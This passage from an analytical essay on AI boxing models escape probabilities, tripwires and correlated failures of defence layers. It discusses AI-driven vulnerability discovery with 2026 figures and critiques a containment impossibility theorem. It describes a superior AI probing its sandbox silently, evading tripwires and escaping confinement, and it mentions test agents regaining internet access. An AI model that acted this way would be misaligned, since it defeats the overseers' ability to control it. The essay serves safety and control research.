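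The weak assumption is that escape attempts are independent. If none of an adversary's attacks works on a box, repeating them will not help. Suppose nine boxes in ten have no flaw the adversary could ever exploit, while the tenth has one that gives each attempt a 1% chance of success. A single attempt on a randomly chosen box succeeds 0.1% of the time. With repeated attempts on that box, the chance of escape approaches 10%, whereas it would approach 100% if each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance.

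| Attempts | Every box gives a 0.1% chance | One box in ten gives a 1% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10% |

In the last column, the danger levels off at the share of boxes that have a flaw. After the first few hundred attempts, further attempts hardly matter, and the danger depends mainly on how likely the keepers are to have built a sound box. The 63% figure is closer to the truth if the box keeps changing, because each update can introduce a new flaw, as the 2022 fix to KVM did. If each update had a 1% chance of doing so, monthly updates for ten years would have a 70% chance of introducing at least one flaw.

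Both columns also assume that the keepers let the AI go on trying. If tripwires catch a fraction $d$ of failed attempts and the keepers shut the AI down for good the first time, an adversary whose attempts each succeed with probability $p$ escapes with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $d = 0.1$, this is about 1%, so catching only one failure in ten makes a near-certain escape unlikely. Tripwires are therefore well worth having against a clumsy adversary. But a superior adversary would do most of its searching silently, by reasoning about the code, and act only when its chance of success was high. The formula also holds only if detection leads to a shutdown, and OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the warning in June.

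### Layers that fail together

Keepers can also put one barrier behind another. If three layers each fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. Now suppose that one common cause breaks all three layers 0.1% of the time. Each layer alone still fails 1% of the time, so separate tests of the layers would reveal nothing unusual. But all three now fail together about once in a thousand, which is a thousand times as often. A fourth layer exposed to the same cause would make almost no difference.

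Several layers of isolation can fail from a common cause. If a container runs inside a virtual machine on a single processor, both layers depend on that processor. An administrator's password may open every layer, and the same engineer may have configured them all. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) takes nuclear power stations as a model for AI boxing because they have several independent lines of defence, but he also describes how the spent fuel pools at Fukushima were inside the reactor buildings, so the meltdown affected them too.

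Turchin lists around 30 measures for confining an AI and assumes, for illustration, that each fails 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, all 30 measures fail together only 4.2% of the time ($0.9^{30}$). But he notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued, in a different context, against multiplying many small probabilities in this way. Turchin suggests one possible reason for the objection, that an agent capable enough to get past one measure may be capable enough to get past them all.

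The adversary's ability would then itself be a common cause of failure, as it was for Madnick and Donovan's two layers. Keepers can weaken this effect by using layers that take different skills to defeat. An AI's skill at finding memory errors, for example, is no help against a locked door or an optical fibre with no light source at one end. Keepers can't remove the effect entirely, because a strategically superior adversary by definition has several skills, including predicting how its keepers will respond.

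### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use AI too, and they have some advantages. They can search the sandbox for flaws before the adversary is in it, with the source code, test machines and no need for stealth. Mozilla argues in a post that attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw while defenders had too much code to cover completely, and that this advantage shrinks as flaws become easier to find. It claims that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all.

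The figures for 2026 show that software makers have at least repaired far more flaws than before. The first row of the table comes from KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), which relays a count of entries in the public list of known flaws (CVE). The other rows come from NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026).

| | All of 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws added to the public list | 48,150 | 97,664 (to 14 November) |
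| Security fixes in Chrome for computers | 270 | 3,686 (to October) |
| Microsoft flaws whose fix users must install | 1,209 | 4,265 |
| Oracle security fixes | 1,379 | 3,561 |
| Flaws that a US agency confirmed attackers had used | 245 | 283 |

AI's contribution to this increase is uncertain. A manager at the security company VulnCheck attributes most of it to AI-assisted searching. But according to KIberblick, VulnCheck had credited only 442 of the year's flaws, about 0.5%, to Anthropic by 9 November, with the rest spread among many researchers and companies.

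None of these figures shows that the stock of flaws is running out. If it were, the same effort should turn up fewer flaws each month. International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) reports a record of nearly 17,500 new flaws for October, about four times as many as a year earlier. The increase doesn't show that the stock is inexhaustible either, because more people are now searching, with better models.

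Firefox is a better test because Mozilla has searched it intensively for flaws. Buntz (2026), in *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity*, reports that Firefox's security fixes rose from 31 in April 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Buntz adds that only three of the 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview received their own entry in the public list, and describes the rest as less serious. That inference is doubtful because Mozilla used to group the memory errors its own staff found under a single entry.

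Mozilla has since begun to list each of these errors separately. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain the change in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* and warn that such counts do not reliably measure security. The total for Firefox 159, released on 27 October, therefore cannot be compared with earlier ones. According to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026), the release fixed 167 flaws, of which 13 allowed an escape from the browser's sandbox. OpenAI reported 41 of the flaws, all of high severity. About eight months of searching by Mozilla with leading AI models had evidently not cleared the browser of serious flaws, though some of those OpenAI found may have been in new code.

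Mozilla fixed 22 flaws in Firefox after scanning it with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and 271 after scanning it with the next model, Mythos Preview. The two searches may have differed in length and scope, so the counts are only roughly comparable. Still, someone who had fixed the 22 and found nothing more with Opus 4.6 might have concluded that Firefox was nearly free of flaws, when a model released a few months later could find hundreds. This is worrying for anyone confining a superior AI, because they would by definition be searching for flaws with a weaker tool than the AI.

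One way to estimate how many flaws remain is to borrow a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Two teams search independently. If one finds $n_1$ flaws, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ are common to both, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one team finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, with 40 in common, the estimated total is 200. The teams have found 140 different flaws, so about 60 remain. The method requires independent searches and flaws that are about equally easy to find. Two similar AI models would tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which would make the overlap large and the estimate of what remains too low.

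Finding a flaw doesn't repair it, either. ProPublica, in an article republished by Techdirt, reports that a Microsoft manager told engineers at a meeting in May that Mythos Preview was finding flaws faster than the company could patch them. In April alone, it had found 90 critical flaws in SharePoint, a widely used document-sharing program. Jacobs, in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, relays a warning from Firefox's technical chief that many volunteers who maintain open-source software have neither access to such models nor time to deal with the flaws these models find. Hurried repairs also cause problems. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, connect outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November with the rush to patch, though the evidence is only suggestive.

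A fix can even help an attacker for a while. Thomas explains in *Firefox* that a fix may be visible in a program's public code before most users have installed it, and that an AI can quickly work out what the fix changed. Mozilla now plans to stagger its fixes so that clues to flaws in different layers do not appear at the same time. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports VulnCheck figures showing that the median delay between a flaw's publication and its first use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

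So far, attackers do not seem to have gained much from the increase in listed flaws. The number listed doubled, but the number that the US agency confirmed attackers had used rose by only 16%. NDTV cautions that evidence of attacks often appears months later.

The people confining an AI are in a better position than Microsoft or Mozilla. They only have to update a few machines, while those companies have millions of users, so they can install every fix before they start the AI. They can also choose a small system, remove what they don't need and then stop changing it, so the number of flaws only goes down. Mozilla cannot stop adding features to its browser, and it worries that code written by AI may become too complicated for people to understand. If that happens, new flaws could appear faster than anyone finds them.

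Whether searching for flaws is enough to hold a cleverer adversary depends on whether defenders can eventually find them all. Mozilla expects that they can, because people design software like Firefox in separate parts so that they can reason about it. If defenders do find every flaw, the adversary has nothing left to exploit. If they can't, the flaws that remain after their search are the ones only the adversary can find. Spectre is a reason for doubt, because a search of processors for the types of flaw known before 2018 would not have found it. Mozilla's prediction is about software, and its evidence comes from one program.

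### A theorem about containment

Some writers argue that mathematics already rules out containment, which would make it unnecessary to study the record. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases this argument on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

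The proof supposes that there is a perfect harm checker, which always reports correctly whether running a given program on a given input will harm people. For any program $T$ and input $I$, one can write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if $T$ stops, because otherwise it never reaches the second step. Applying the checker to the new program would therefore show whether $T$ stops. Since no procedure can determine that in every case, no perfect harm checker can exist.

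To extend this result to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a general checker for harm, which cannot exist, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

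Ordinary isolation doesn't need the checker. A page table keeps the tax program out of other programs' memory without any prediction of what it would do there. Keeping a machine in a locked room with no network connection blocks harmful and harmless messages alike. Both methods block some safe actions, so neither meets the paper's definition, but the people confining the program may be willing to accept this, as Lampson was.

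The proof itself relies on isolation. $T$ must not harm anyone while it runs, because otherwise the new program could do harm before $T$ stops. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this step by stating that a Turing machine, the idealized computer in the proof, is isolated from the external world. They introduce the theorem by imagining a perfectly contained AI and asking whether experts could verify that it was safe to let out. The theorem is a good answer to that question, but it has very little bearing on whether the container would hold.

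The theorem does have some bearing on the permitted channel if the AI's answer is a program, because no method can determine without error in every case whether running a program would do harm. But the keepers can choose which errors to accept. The theorem allows a checker that passes only programs with a valid safety proof, though such a checker will reject many harmless ones. The paper describes formal verification as unusable for a superintelligence because it works only for restricted kinds of program. That is a fair point about verifying the AI, but the seL4 proofs are about the kernel, and they cover whatever program runs on it.

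Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) raised a different objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas developers care about particular ones. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also suggests that developers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, which is less convincing now that AI agents routinely write and run code. The distinction between arbitrary and particular programs still stands, though CSER adds that an AI's behaviour may be too complicated to predict in practice.

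Alfonseca later told Synced (2021) that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all", a milder conclusion than the one in his paper's title.

### Holding for ever, for a while, or for a few questions

People who disagree about AI boxing are often arguing about different claims. One is that isolation could hold a superior AI indefinitely. A weaker claim is that isolation could delay its escape long enough to be useful. The most cautious is that isolation could work only if the keepers barely used the AI.

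Few writers on boxing argue that it could work indefinitely. Yampolskiy considers long-term, secure confinement unlikely, yet Alfonseca and colleagues quote him as writing in 2012 that an AI should never leave the box "regardless of circumstances". If he is right on both points, the AI's keepers must not release it and cannot expect to hold it, so they need another solution before the box fails. Turchin expects any containment system to break eventually if millions of AIs run for many years. He reports that Yudkowsky has often stressed that developers who need a box have most likely failed already.

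According to Turchin, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested a design that relies much less on flawless isolation software. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The machine that runs the AI would handle only numbers that are meaningless without a key, and the keepers would hold the key elsewhere. Turchin objects that encrypting more of an AI makes it less useful. The method also makes calculation many times slower, and the keepers would still have to decrypt and read the answers.

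The pessimists are right that boxes made of ordinary hypervisors and operating systems would fail in the long run. These systems change every month, and in 2026 alone researchers found at least five flaws of the relevant kind in KVM or the host code around it. The argument from past escapes is much weaker against a small, verified and unchanging system on its own hardware, because there is hardly any record of such systems failing, or of a superior adversary attacking one. Whether such a system would hold is therefore uncertain, and the sparse record falls well short of justifying confidence that it would. Neither kind of system protects the person who reads the AI's output.

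The claim that isolation can delay an escape has the best support. Yampolskiy hopes that his protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. It is hard to say how long the delay would be. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service and resumed its tests in July, the agents were back on the internet within a day, whereas the HACMS red team had made no progress after six weeks. The boxes and adversaries were very different, but the gap between the results suggests that the quality of the box matters a great deal.

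A delay also helps only if people use it. During a single run, the operators need to notice an escape attempt and stop the AI before it succeeds. Over several years, researchers would have to find a way to make the AI safe without a box. In his 2021 report on the risk from power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats controlling an AI's circumstances as one approach, alongside controlling its objectives and its capabilities. A box is a way to control circumstances, and it can make up for some weakness in the other two approaches, but less so as the AI becomes more capable.

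Turchin is the main advocate of limited use. He thinks each use of an AI at full power carries some risk of catastrophe that nobody can reduce to zero, so its keepers should limit how often they use it. If the risk is one in 10,000 per question, they can ask 1,000 questions and still have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. He recommends using the powerful AI to turn a problem into one that weaker tools can solve. For example, the keepers might ask it once for a program that searches for life-extending drugs, and then run only that program.

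This is sensible advice for AI systems near human ability, where Turchin expects boxing to help. His intuitive bet is that an AI equivalent to about ten people working together would be safe to use with suitable confinement, and he guesses that one equivalent to over a thousand would break most defences. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would be too dangerous to use even once, whatever the question.

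Turchin's example also shows that limiting the number of questions may do little to reduce the risk. A program that searches for drugs could run for years outside the box, extending the AI's influence long after its single use. An agent can also try thousands of commands during a single task before it answers. Keepers who follow Turchin's approach would therefore have to limit what the AI can do within each run as well as the number of runs.

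Commercial pressure works against all such limits. Turchin estimates that a full containment system could take hundreds or thousands of people several years to build and cost billions of dollars. He also estimates that a very effectively isolated AI might be useful for little besides abstract mathematics. Even if one developer contained its AI, a less careful developer's AI might escape. Developers who trust their containment may also run more dangerous experiments inside it, which Turchin compares to a rider going faster because of wearing a helmet.
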